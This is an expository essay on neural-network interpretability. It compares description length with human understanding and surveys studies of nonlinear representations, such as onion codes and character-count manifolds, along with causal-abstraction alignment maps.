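Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes the rules, since eight bits specify each one. Estimates of epiplexity are less precise than its definition. A simple method uses the area between the error curve and the error's final value. A more rigorous method usually gives results several times smaller, but the two tend to rank datasets in the same order.

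The order in which an observer sees the data also matters. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the position first. Both formats contain the same games, and with unlimited computation the order would make almost no difference to the total information. But with enough training, the position-first format was harder for the models to predict, and they extracted more structure from it. Similarly, rearranging a glossary could make it easier or harder to learn from without changing its length.

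Gauderis and colleagues suggest epiplexity as a better basis for future measures of complexity. It could not replace interpretation complexity on its own, because a low value does not mean that something is easy to understand. Rule 15 scores low because there is little to learn, and rule 30 because the observer can't learn anything. Time-bounded entropy separates these two cases, so a measure of reading effort would need both quantities. It would also need to model the reader realistically. The experiments used neural networks with a limited number of arithmetic operations, while people have limited working memory and rely heavily on concepts they already have. The definition can accommodate other limits by restricting the set of programs, but someone would first have to describe the human limits precisely.

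### What slows human readers down

*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) measured human effort directly. The study recruited 600 people online and showed them short sets of if-then rules about the preferences or medical treatment of imaginary aliens. Participants also saw facts about an alien, along with a recommended meal or drug, and decided whether the recommendation fitted the rules. The study used aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge.

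Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 people for a larger version of the earlier experiment. They added two tasks, predicting a recommendation and judging whether changing one fact would change the answer. Excluding people who failed the practice questions left 452 participants in the earlier experiment and 367 in the later one. The table gives the range of estimated changes in response time for correct answers across the meal and drug versions.

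| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3 to 3.8 s | 1.0 to 1.2 s |
| One more new concept | 4.6 to 8.4 s | 5.9 to 6.0 s |
| Naming the new concepts instead of spelling them out each time | 11.8 to 15.3 s | 7.9 to 13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 2.1 to 2.4 s | 0.9 to 1.9 s, not significant |

Longer explanations took longer to use, but new concepts slowed people down more than extra lines did. Both teams were surprised that named concepts slowed people down. Naming is a way to compress text. Writing out a five-word phrase ten times takes 50 words, while defining a one-word name for it and using the name ten times takes 16. Reusing a box keeps representation complexity low in the same way, because the measure counts the box's contents only once. Repetition, which compression is meant to remove,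 slowed readers only slightly.

The size of the naming penalty is uncertain because each definition also added a line. Explanations contained three new concepts on average, so naming added about three lines. At the rates in the table, those lines would account for most of the penalty in the earlier study (roughly 10 to 11 seconds), but only 3 to 4 seconds of it in the later one.

The design also put names at a disadvantage. Lage and colleagues used each named concept only twice in an explanation, and every question concerned a different alien, so participants had little chance to make up for the effort of learning it. Some names were actively unhelpful. In one example from Narayanan and colleagues, "windy" meant that the alien was checking the news or coughing. Familiar concepts can help. Lage and colleagues mention that people remember the letters CIAFBINSA more easily once they see them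 as CIA, FBI and NSA, and cite an earlier study in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes helped people work out a program's answers faster.

Neither study found much effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded many people who made mistakes, so any extra difficulty would mostly have led to longer response times. This makes response time the more informative measure, but the studies don't show how people would do if they were in a hurry.

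### Do people prefer shorter rules?

Speed is only one sign of a good explanation. To study whether people find short rules more plausible, Fürnkranz and colleagues paired short and long rules that covered similar numbers of cases, such as a rule that identifies edible mushrooms by smell alone and one that lists four visible properties. Participants made 1,002 judgments across 158 pairs about which rule seemed more plausible.

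People tended to prefer longer rules in two of the four subject areas. The rank correlation between extra length and preference was 0.37 for rules about mushrooms and 0.20 for rules about the quality of life in cities. Length made no significant difference to preference for rules about traffic accidents or films.

Some of this preference may have come from misreading the word "and", since people sometimes take "friends and colleagues" to include anyone who is either. In a second experiment, the researchers added test questions to check that participants read "and" as requiring every condition. The correlation for cities fell to −0.03, while the one for mushrooms stayed at 0.28. The added questions also changed who took part, because the share who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms.

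A rule can sound convincing to someone who could not apply it correctly, so these results are weak evidence about how much effort it takes to work out a rule's consequences. They count against the assumption that people always favour the shorter of two equally general explanations. Prior knowledge may decide which length works better. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an experiment in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand for data on labour relations, which the experimenters expected them to know about, and smaller models easier for data on contact lenses.

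### From rule lists to network components

Rule lists differ from network components in ways that limit what these experiments can show. Participants received finished explanations in ordinary words and did not have to discover anything themselves. The response-time studies used lists of at most about ten lines. Rules are also exact, whereas a network component may respond weakly to many things and strongly to a few. The finding that new concepts take extra time to understand is the most likely to apply to components, because components often correspond to combinations that readers have no word for. The number of seconds per concept probably does not apply, since a researcher might learn a component once and use it in hundreds of explanations.

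*Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) provides closer evidence from image models. It reports human studies in which explanations became much less useful once they involved more than 32 concepts. Existing methods used hundreds or thousands. The GPT-2 SAE has about 65 entries active at a time. The tasks are different, but a representation that is sparse relative to a dictionary of 25,000 entries can still give a reader too much to keep track of.

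In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of describing activations in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. One used single neurons, and the other used *principal components*, directions chosen so that the first captures as much of the variation in the activations as possible and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains. A relatively small number of principal components accounted for much of the variation, and people in a user study found the most important components significantly more interpretable than the most important neurons. In this case, the more compact description was also easier to understand. However, the study does not isolate the effect of length, because AlexNet spreads its representations over many neurons, which puts single neurons at a separate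 disadvantage.

Dey and colleagues (2020) come closer to holding length fixed. They built an artificial layer of 28 filters that respond to stripes, so they knew in advance that three properties mattered: the spacing of the stripes, their angle and the position of the light and dark bands. They then summarised the layer's activations with three directions. Principal components revealed spacing and position but not angle. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, revealed all three. The standard software for the second method starts from the same three-dimensional summary as principal components and only changes the axes within it. The two descriptions therefore had the same number of parts and preserved the same information, but one was easier to read. The researchers judged the pictures themselves and warn that people tend to notice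 the properties they expect to see.

A complete description can still be hard to understand. On their project page, Dey and colleagues point out that the most complete explanation of a layer would be its equation, which is hard to interpret. A reader can use the equation to calculate any output but still has to work out what the outputs represent.

### Compression without comprehension

A computer can compress a physics textbook to a fraction of its size without understanding any physics, and a person cannot read the resulting zip file until they unpack it. Some theorists nonetheless deny that there is any gap between compressing something and understanding it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin put this view as "comprehension is compression", and the zip file is an obvious objection to it.

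Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, argue that understanding and compression are closely connected but not identical. On their account, people understand a subject when they have a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. The model lets them predict things, so they don't need to store those things separately. Understanding therefore makes compression possible, but compression can also have other sources.

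Their example is Tycho Brahe's record of planetary movements, two decades of observations that Johannes Kepler condensed into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the record by abbreviating recurring terms, without learning anything new about planets. This suggests an answer to the zip-file objection. Every successful compression exploits some structure, because data without regularity cannot be shortened. A zip program exploits repeated strings of characters in the written record, whereas Kepler exploited the relations between the planets' positions, which are what an astronomer wants to understand.

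Queloz and Beckmann note that any compressor can also serve as a predictor, so prediction alone doesn't separate the two cases. A zip program, for example, predicts that earlier strings will recur. The difference is whether the predictions are about the record itself or the thing it describes. Similarly, a short code for a network's activations might exploit repetition in the text that researchers fed it, and reveal little about how the network computes its outputs.

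Kepler's laws also show that an explanation can be illuminating but laborious to use. To find where Mars will be on a particular night, an astronomer has to solve an equation that has no simple exact solution, usually by repeated approximation. A printed almanac is much longer than the laws, but the astronomer can look up the position directly. The almanac is therefore better for pointing a telescope, even though the laws are better for understanding why planets move as they do. Similarly, which description of a neural network is easier to use depends on the questions interpretability researchers want to answer.

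Queloz and Beckmann argue that people prefer simple principles partly for social reasons. People have to demonstrate their understanding to others and pass it on, so they favour explanations that fit into a conversation. A machine trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do this, and they expect it to develop "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for people to follow. Minimising description length encourages some brevity, but it assumes a recipient who already knows the code and has unlimited time to decode the description.

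Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that networks often do capture real patterns, which are regularities that allow both compression and better-than-chance prediction. But he thinks their understanding is usually "fractured", meaning that it consists of many pieces that each work locally and are expressed in variables that don't match the natural ones for the subject. For example, he trained a network with 697 parameters to reproduce a smooth landscape defined exactly by a formula with one wave-like term and two bell-shaped terms. The network approximates the landscape with a patchwork of flat pieces. A faithful account of the network would have to describe those pieces, even though the formula would be a short and readable account of the landscape.

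## Replacing linear features with nonlinear ones

Gauderis and colleagues warn that a refinement can lengthen the glossary by replacing linearly alignable components with nonlinear ones. They cite Elhage and colleagues' paper on superposition for this but give no experiment of their own. Most of that paper is about features stored as directions, but an appendix describes a code that packs two numbers into one. The code is simple enough that one can calculate what the packing saves and what a reader loses.

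### Packing two numbers into one

Suppose a network has to pass on two independent numbers, x and y, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, but has room for only one number, t. Elhage and colleagues consider the code

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z,

where Z is a whole number and ⌊Zx⌋ means Zx rounded down. With Z = 10, the code splices decimal digits. If x = 0.73 and y = 0.25, then t = 0.725, where the first digit comes from x and the rest from y.

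To unpack t, the reader multiplies it by Z. The whole part of the result shows which of Z equal intervals x lies in, and the fractional part is y. For example, if Z = 3, x = 0.70 and y = 0.25, then t = 0.75 and 3t = 2.25. So x lies in the top third of its range, and y is exactly 0.25. The best guess for x is the middle of that third, about 0.83.

Guessing the middle of an interval of width 1/Z gives a mean squared error of 1/(12Z²) for x. The error for y is zero, so the average over the two is 1/(24Z²). A linear code stores a single weighted sum of the two numbers and reads it back with a linear map. Each number has variance 1/12, and the linear code can account for at most half of their combined variance, so its average error is at least 1/24. At Z = 3, this bound is nine times the error of the nonlinear code.

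Suppose the network uses the packed code but the reader only has a linear map. A linear readout recovers a share of each variable's variance equal to that variable's squared correlation with t. Like x and y, t is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. Its covariance with x is (1 − 1/Z²)/12, the variance of the rounded part of x, and its covariance with y is 1/(12Z). The linear readout therefore recovers (1 − 1/Z²)² of the variance of x and 1/Z² of the variance of y. The table gives the results for Z = 3.

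| Number passed on | Readout | Variance of x recovered | Variance of y recovered | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x alone | Linear | 100% | 0% | 0.0417 |
| Average of x and y | Linear | 50% | 50% | 0.0417 |
| Packed t | Linear | 79% | 11% | 0.0458 |
| Packed t | Nonlinear | 89% | 100% | 0.0046 |

The packed number carries far more information than x alone, but reading it with a linear map gives a larger error than if the network had dropped y. Changing Z doesn't help, because the two recovered shares add up to 1 − 1/Z² + 1/Z⁴, which is below 1 for every Z ≥ 2.

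A reader who knows the code has no such trouble, and the glossary entry is short: the whole part of 3t gives x, and the remainder gives y. Discovering the entry is hard because a nearly correct guess can be useless. Someone who assumed Z = 4 in the example above would compute 4t = 3 and conclude that y was 0. The code also magnifies small errors in t. Changing t from 0.66 to 0.67 moves the decoded x from the middle third to the top third and changes the decoded y from 0.98 to 0.01.

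Although the code uses rounding, t is still a weighted sum of y and the rounded x. Elhage and colleagues remark that one can view such schemes as linear representations with unusual features. In the terms introduced earlier, the code has linear representation but not linear accessibility.

### Why such codes might be rare

Elhage and colleagues doubt that networks make much use of nonlinear packing. Most of the computation in a network is linear, so it would have to unpack the numbers before doing much with them. Packing would therefore be useful only if the network carried the numbers across many layers before using them. Such codes are also probably hard to learn. A network computes continuous functions, so it cannot round exactly. It would have to approximate each jump with a steep slope, and the slopes in the packing and unpacking steps would have to line up. Approximation alone doesn't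 rule out such a code, since the code still beat linear ones at Z = 3 when each slope was 0.1 wide.

Their third reason is the number of neurons the nonlinear code needs. They estimate that packing and unpacking take 12 ReLU neurons for each of the Z segments, so the code starts to beat a linear one only at 36 neurons in total. Superposition, by contrast, becomes very efficient when features are rare and there are many dimensions. They believe it keeps this advantage in large models, but they describe this belief as intuition.

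The 36 neurons also add to representation complexity. Packing saves room in the activations, but L_rep counts the wiring and the contents of the boxes. Under the code that Gauderis and colleagues used for their classifier, removing a wire saves 16 bits. If each neuron has an input weight, an output weight and a bias, at 8 bits each, the 36 neurons take 36 × 3 × 8 = 864 bits. Packing therefore lowers L_rep only if it removes more than 54 wires. The example shows how a linear reader can fail to decode a compact code, but it supports the claim about L_rep only for networks that carry the packed number far enough to save that many wires.

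### Onion representations

A network can learn a code of this kind through ordinary training. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 arbitrary symbols. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and stores all its memory of that input in a single list of numbers, called its state. After the last token, the network had to reproduce the whole sequence from its state, receiving each token it produced as its next input. Networks whose state had 48 numbers got 95% of sequences entirely right, and those with 128 or more got practically all of them right.

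The researchers first guessed that the state had a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence. To test this, they ran a network on two sequences, copied the supposed subspace for a position from one state into the other, and checked whether the network then repeated the sequence with the new token in that position. They used a learning procedure to search for the subspaces that made this work best. They next guessed that each subspace held a pair of neighbouring tokens.

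Neither guess explained the smallest networks. The researchers then looked at the networks' *gates*, the numbers that control how much of each new input enters the state. In the small networks, all the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on. This suggested that a token's vector has the same direction wherever the token appears, and that the token's position determines only the vector's size.

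A simplified version shows how the code works. Let **a** and **b** be the directions for two tokens, and let each position be ten times smaller than the one before. The sequence b, a, b becomes

h = **b** + 0.1 **a** + 0.01 **b** = 1.01 **b** + 0.1 **a**.

The largest part of h is **b**, so the network outputs b and subtracts **b**, leaving 0.1 **a** + 0.01 **b**. It then outputs a and subtracts 0.1 **a**, which leaves 0.01 **b** for the final b. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation* because the network peels off one layer at a time. The coefficient of **b** in h is 1.01, and its digits encode that b occurs in the first and third positions, much as the digits of t encoded both x and y.

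To test the idea, they changed a token by editing the state directly:

new state = old state + s(j) × (vector for new token − vector for old token).

The scale s(j) is a function of the position j with four learned parameters for each dimension of the state. The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced the intended sequence.

| Intervention | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
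| Linear, one subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, one subspace per pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The column headings give the size of the state. The test in the first row is harder than the other two because it usually changed several positions at once. This can't explain the failures in the smallest networks, though, since the test in the second row changed only one token and its results there were almost as bad. The linear method also worked on small networks trained without feeding their outputs back in, so the size of the state did not cause its failures. The scaling rule also matters, since accuracy fell to 21% when the two numbers that set how the scale varies with position were fixed.

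Here the limited space was in the network, not in a description of it. The network would need to tell apart 30 × 9 = 270 directions in a state of 48 or 64 numbers if it used a separate direction for every token in every position. The onion code needs only 30 directions, one for each token, at different sizes. Learning this code was easier than Elhage and colleagues' reasons would suggest, because the network already had most of what it needed to decode it. Its output step picks the dominant token, and feeding that token back in lets the network remove it, so it doesn't need a separate unpacking circuit.

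Once found, the rule takes one sentence to state, but applying it takes more work because a reader who wants the seventh token has to remove the first six. Making the probe more flexible isn't enough on its own. Csordás and colleagues trained several probes on the state of networks with 64 dimensions. A linear probe failed to recover the sequence, and so did a small neural network that predicted all the tokens at once. A probe built to remove the tokens in order was about 98% accurate.

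### Two descriptions of the same network

Both kinds of description work for the largest networks, which have a state of 1,024 numbers, so their lengths can be compared directly. The onion description has 30 token vectors and four scaling numbers per dimension, or 34 × 1,024 = 34,816 numbers. The linear description with one subspace per position uses a rotation matrix with 1,024² = 1,048,576 entries and a list that assigns each rotated dimension to a position. At 8 bits per number, the onion description takes 278,528 bits and the rotation matrix alone takes about 8.4 million.

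This looks like the trade-off that Gauderis and colleagues had in mind. The nonlinear description is about 30 times shorter and nearly as accurate, but reading a token requires peeling layers instead of looking in one place. However, the ranking depends on which linear description is used for comparison. According to Csordás and colleagues, the largest networks store each position in its own set of the state's original dimensions. If that makes the rotation unnecessary, assigning each of 1,024 dimensions to one of nine positions or to none takes only about 3,400 bits. Listing each of the 30 tokens' values in every dimension adds 245,760 bits. The total is about 249,000 bits, slightly less than for the onion description, and the linear version is also easier to use.

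The onion intervention's success in these networks also shows that a description can be accurate without matching how a network stores its information. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention works in the large networks because their gates also close in order, which a flexible scaling rule can imitate.

The onion code suits a sequence that a network recalls in order or in reverse, but it cannot serve as a general memory. Csordás and colleagues tested only one kind of recurrent network on one simple task, so it is unclear how far the finding extends. They suspect that similar codes could appear in large language models, which have to fit an enormous number of features into relatively few dimensions.

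### Counting characters on a curve

Nonlinear components can also make a network easier to understand. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only a list of numbered tokens, which vary in length, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are and whether the next word will fit. In one of the paper's prompts, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters, including its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

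The researchers first used a dictionary of 10 million sparse features, similar to that of an SAE. Ten of them tracked the character count. One was active when the line had roughly 35 to 55 characters, another at roughly 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider further along the line. At most counts, two features were active at once. This overlap suggested that the features covered stretches of a continuous curve.

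To find the curve, the team averaged the model's activations separately for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve like a distorted spring, and six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among them. This curve is a *manifold*, a smooth shape that looks flat from close up. Replacing the six-dimensional part of an activation with the average for a different count changed when the model broke the line. Deleting that part had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

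A curve represents character counts better than a straight line or a separate dimension for each count. A straight line would either put neighbouring counts too close together to distinguish or require very large activations for the higher counts. Separate dimensions would require 150 of them. A curve in a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinct, and the model can shift all of them along the curve with a single linear map. One attention head compares the count with the line width by twisting the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The match is therefore strongest when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, because one head alone would respond similarly to 5 and 17 remaining characters.

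The final decision, whether to start a new line, is simpler. The model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, a boundary of this kind ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

### The complexity tax

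Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. But the feature description breaks the computation into many small pieces and interactions, and they call the resulting burden on the reader a *complexity tax*. For example, if ten features represented the line width and ten represented the count, describing the attention head in terms of features would require up to 100 interactions between them, whereas in terms of curves the head performs one twist.

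By a rough count, the curve also takes fewer numbers to write down. If an activation has d numbers, ten feature directions take 10d. The curve takes 6d for its six axes and 6 × 150 = 900 more for the positions of the 150 counts, so it is shorter when d exceeds 225. Even GPT-2's activations have 768 numbers. The glossary also shrinks, from ten overlapping ranges to one entry, "characters since the last line break", so representation complexity and interpretation complexity both fall in this case.

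Unlike the packed number and the onion, the curve can be read with a linear probe, so its meaning is still linearly alignable. A linear probe on the activations explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count (R² = 0.985). Using the curve removes the need for ten awkward labels and keeps the simple linear readout.

Finding the simpler description took a lot of work. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first using only probes and interventions, partly because they were looking for the count along a single direction. They then used sparse features to learn which quantities the model tracked and where. Even then, dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the team tested them on specially prepared text. They warn that the geometric approach takes researchers a lot of time and is straightforward mainly for continuous variables that researchers already know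 about.

### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

Later work suggests that the character count is not an isolated case. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, sentences that differed mainly in one property, such as an age, a temperature, a colour or a day of the week. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces on which similar values lay close together. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly.

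An SAE can describe such a shape in different ways. In *compact capture*, the directions of a small, fixed set of dictionary entries span the space containing the shape, and the entries' strengths act as coordinates. In *tiling*, different entries cover different stretches of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on the model's activations and counted how many entries it took to reconstruct each shape. Adding entries kept improving accuracy well beyond the number of dimensions the shape occupied. They call this regime *dilution*, because the reconstruction is spread across many partly redundant entries and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

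Tiling can be easy to read when people already have concepts for the tiles. On the circle for days of the week, different entries responded to different days, and a reader may find seven entries named after the days easier to understand than one circle with two coordinates. Most of the SAEs represented years with some entries for the last digit and others for the decade. With ten of each, 20 entries could identify any year in a century, using a system familiar from ordinary numerals. Tiled character counts are harder to read, because hardly anyone has a concept for "between 35 and 55 characters into the line".

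Researchers can sometimes reassemble the pieces afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues grouped entries by how often they activate together or exclude one another, after adjusting for how often each is active. This recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found an unexpected one that tracks uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping entries by the similarity of their directions did not work, because entries for distant parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues consider regrouping an unreliable workaround because some entries respond to parts of several shapes.

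The two teams differ somewhat on how arbitrary the pieces are. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs learn different entries in different training runs because many ways of tiling the same shape are equally good. Gurnee and colleagues, however, found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. They suspect that the start of the line serves as a natural reference point, which a closed circle such as the days of the week lacks.

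### Dictionaries with curved entries

Another approach is to build the curvature into the dictionary. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) replaces the linear entries of an SAE with quadratic ones, partly because one can define the description length of quadratic functions without reference to data. Three of its four authors also worked on the paper by Gauderis and colleagues.

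An ordinary SAE entry measures how far an activation h extends along a direction w, which is the product w·h. The simplest quadratic entry measures (w·h)². Adding linear entries only produces another direction, but adding quadratic entries can produce new shapes. Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle around zero in the plane of two perpendicular directions, w₁ and w₂. Then

(w₁·h)² + (w₂·h)²

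has the same value for every day, so a single entry can detect that a text mentions a day of the week. The position within the plane shows which day it is. In a model with activations of 768 numbers, this entry would take two directions and two multipliers, or 1,538 numbers, whereas seven separate directions would take 5,376.

Squaring discards the sign, which can make an entry harder to interpret. In the earlier superposition example, h = f₁ − f₂ stored two features as opposite directions. If f₁ means "this text is in French" and f₂ means "this text mentions a dog", then h² is 1 when exactly one feature is on and 0 when both or neither are. One quadratic entry would replace two linear ones, but it would mean "French or a dog, but not both". Dooms and colleagues treat opposite directions as a single concept, which saves an entry when the two directions do belong together.

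In language models, entries that combine several squared terms consistently reduced reconstruction error. Autoencoders built on different geometric assumptions found the same subspaces of the activations, though their individual entries differed. Both results support the idea that much of the structure in these models extends over several dimensions. However, lower reconstruction error doesn't show that people find the entries easier to understand, and the researchers hand-picked their main illustrations.

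### How common are nonlinear features?

Whether language models have nonlinear features depends on what counts as nonlinear. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use a strict standard, focusing on variables of an algorithm that a network carries out, which researchers can change inside the network with predictable effects on its output. In August 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model in which such a variable had a nonlinear representation. They cited the onion representation as a clear case in a small network trained for one task, and noted that language models have linear features that need more than one dimension.

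By that standard, a circular feature is linear, because both of its coordinates are weighted sums of the activations and a researcher can replace the whole plane at once. Only the final conversion of the coordinates into an angle is nonlinear. The onion representation is different because a position has no subspace of its own to replace.

Most of the counterexamples in Lee and colleagues' survey are curves of this milder kind. They include circles for months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, spirals for numbers in addition problems in three language models, and a spiral for the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. The shapes that Bhalla and colleagues found in 2026 also fit within a few dimensions. Like the circle for days of the week, these cases are evidence against the strong linear representation hypothesis but do not meet Geiger and colleagues' stricter standard. *Understanding Unreliability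 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that single directions still approximate some features well over a useful range.

Whether a feature looks linear can also depend on which vectors researchers examine. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) looks for feature directions in centroids instead of activations. Centroids reflect the function that a network applies around an input. In image models, dictionaries built from centroids agreed better between two versions of the same model than dictionaries built from activations did.

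Counting published examples would be a poor way to estimate how common nonlinear features are, because most interpretability methods can only find linear structure. Lee and colleagues' table contains about twice as many studies that support linear representations as studies that found another shape, but this bias in methods could affect that ratio. Csordás and colleagues considered the onion representation only after two linear hypotheses had failed on a network that clearly solved its task. Researchers rarely know in advance what a large language model must be storing, so they seldom look further when a linear search fails.

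A failed search for linear features is also hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues mention a study that found linear representations in two language models for relations between words that often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives. The models might store the rarer relations in a nonlinear form, store them as many separate facts, or have barely learned them. Trying increasingly flexible nonlinear maps would not show which explanation is right, because a map of unlimited complexity can match almost any algorithm to any network.

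## Why the map from components to concepts must carry a cost

If we ignored the complexity of the map from a network's components to the reader's concepts, almost anything would count as an explanation. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of slightly different states, and someone could label those states with the successive steps of a chess program and conclude that the rock plays chess. Geiger and colleagues recount how Hilary Putnam and John Searle used arguments of this kind against simple theories of when a physical system carries out a computation.

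A stricter test requires that changing a system's state have the same effect as the matching change in the program. The rock fails this test because changing the position in a chess program's memory predictably changes its next move, while no change to the rock has a matching effect. Researchers apply this test to neural networks, but it has the same weakness as the looser test when the map can be arbitrarily complex.

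### Swapping values between two runs

*Causal abstraction* compares a network with a proposed algorithm by changing something inside each and checking whether their outputs still agree. In an example simplified from Geiger and colleagues, a network receives four numbers, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1, and has to answer yes if the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄) both match or neither does. The proposed algorithm computes B₁ (whether x₁ equals x₂) and B₂ (whether x₃ equals x₄), and answers yes if B₁ and B₂ agree.

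The network's middle layer has four neurons: ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and ReLU(x₄ − x₃). The network outputs the absolute difference between the sum of the first two and the sum of the last two, where 0 means yes and 1 means no. An *interchange intervention* runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies the value of one variable from the source run into the base run.

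| | Base | Source | Base with B₁ copied from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1 |
| B₁, B₂ | yes, no | no, yes | no, no |
| Algorithm's answer | no | no | yes |
| Middle neurons | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Network's output | 1 (no) | 1 (no) | 0 (yes) |

Copying the first two neurons has the same effect on the network as copying B₁ has on the algorithm. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree, which is 100% here.

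In this network each variable has its own neurons, but trained networks usually spread a variable over many. Researchers therefore apply an *alignment map*, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates, then convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search learns the map by gradient descent, adjusting it until the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on a harder version of the matching task, no grouping of neurons worked, but rotating a layer's activations was enough.

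Like a glossary, the alignment map specifies which part of the network's state means "the first pair matches". Agreement between outputs cannot supply this information. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if two models agree under every corresponding intervention, their agreement does not show where the low-level model represents each variable.

### Any algorithm in any network

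Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes trivial if the alignment map can be arbitrarily complex. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that solves that task.

| Assumption | How safe it is |
|---|---|
| One could list the possible inputs one by one | Safe for text and digital images |
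| Different inputs give different activations in every layer | Doubtful in general, because a ReLU can erase differences. It holds almost surely for randomly initialised transformers if one ignores rounding |
| In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output | Doubtful for language models with large vocabularies, which may be unable to produce a few of their tokens |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer | Safe for short algorithms and large networks, but false if the algorithm has more successive steps than the network has layers |
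| The network solves the task | True of most networks that anyone wants to explain |

The proof builds the algorithm's answers into the map:

1. Each input leaves a distinct activation, so the map can store the identity of the whole input in every new coordinate. One real number has enough digits for this, much as a single number can hold two packed ones.
2. Swapping a coordinate between two runs then produces a combination that no single input would produce.
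3. The map is free to convert that combination into any unused activation, so it picks one that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. There are always enough unused activations to choose from.

The network contributes only a way to tell inputs apart and activations for each answer. The four-number example has 16 possible inputs, which give 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of base and source. A map built this way amounts to a table of 256 answers for swaps of B₁. With 1,000 possible inputs, the table would need a million answers.

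### Finding algorithms in untrained networks

The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. To find out, Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so the only choice is which neurons to swap. An orthogonal map rotates or reflects the activations. The most flexible was a *reversible network*, a small neural network whose input can be recovered exactly from its output, so the researchers could convert the swapped coordinates back into activations.

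The main task, hierarchical equality, is the matching task with lists of four numbers in place of single digits. For a trained three-layer network, maps built from reversible networks aligned the algorithm with close to perfect accuracy in every layer. Orthogonal maps aligned it well in the early layers and much less well in the last, which on its own might suggest that the network computes the two comparisons early and then discards them. On untrained, randomly initialised networks, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy in the best of five runs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they don't solve the task.

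The exception was an algorithm that copies the first list and does everything else in a single step. Its accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. When the researchers cut the training data from 1.28 million swaps to 1,000, a reversible network fitted over 99% of them, so it could evidently memorise a small table of answers but not a large one.

In another experiment, the researchers knew which algorithm each network used because they had trained it to use that algorithm. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", which is equivalent to "Q and (P or R)", where each letter stands for a comparison between two lists. In a network trained to compute the first formula's intermediate steps, orthogonal maps aligned those steps perfectly at the trained layer, but aligned the second formula's steps only about 75% of the time. In a network trained on the second formula, they aligned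 the first formula's steps about 65% of the time. Reversible networks used as maps aligned both algorithms with both networks almost perfectly, so they could not show which algorithm a network had been trained to use.

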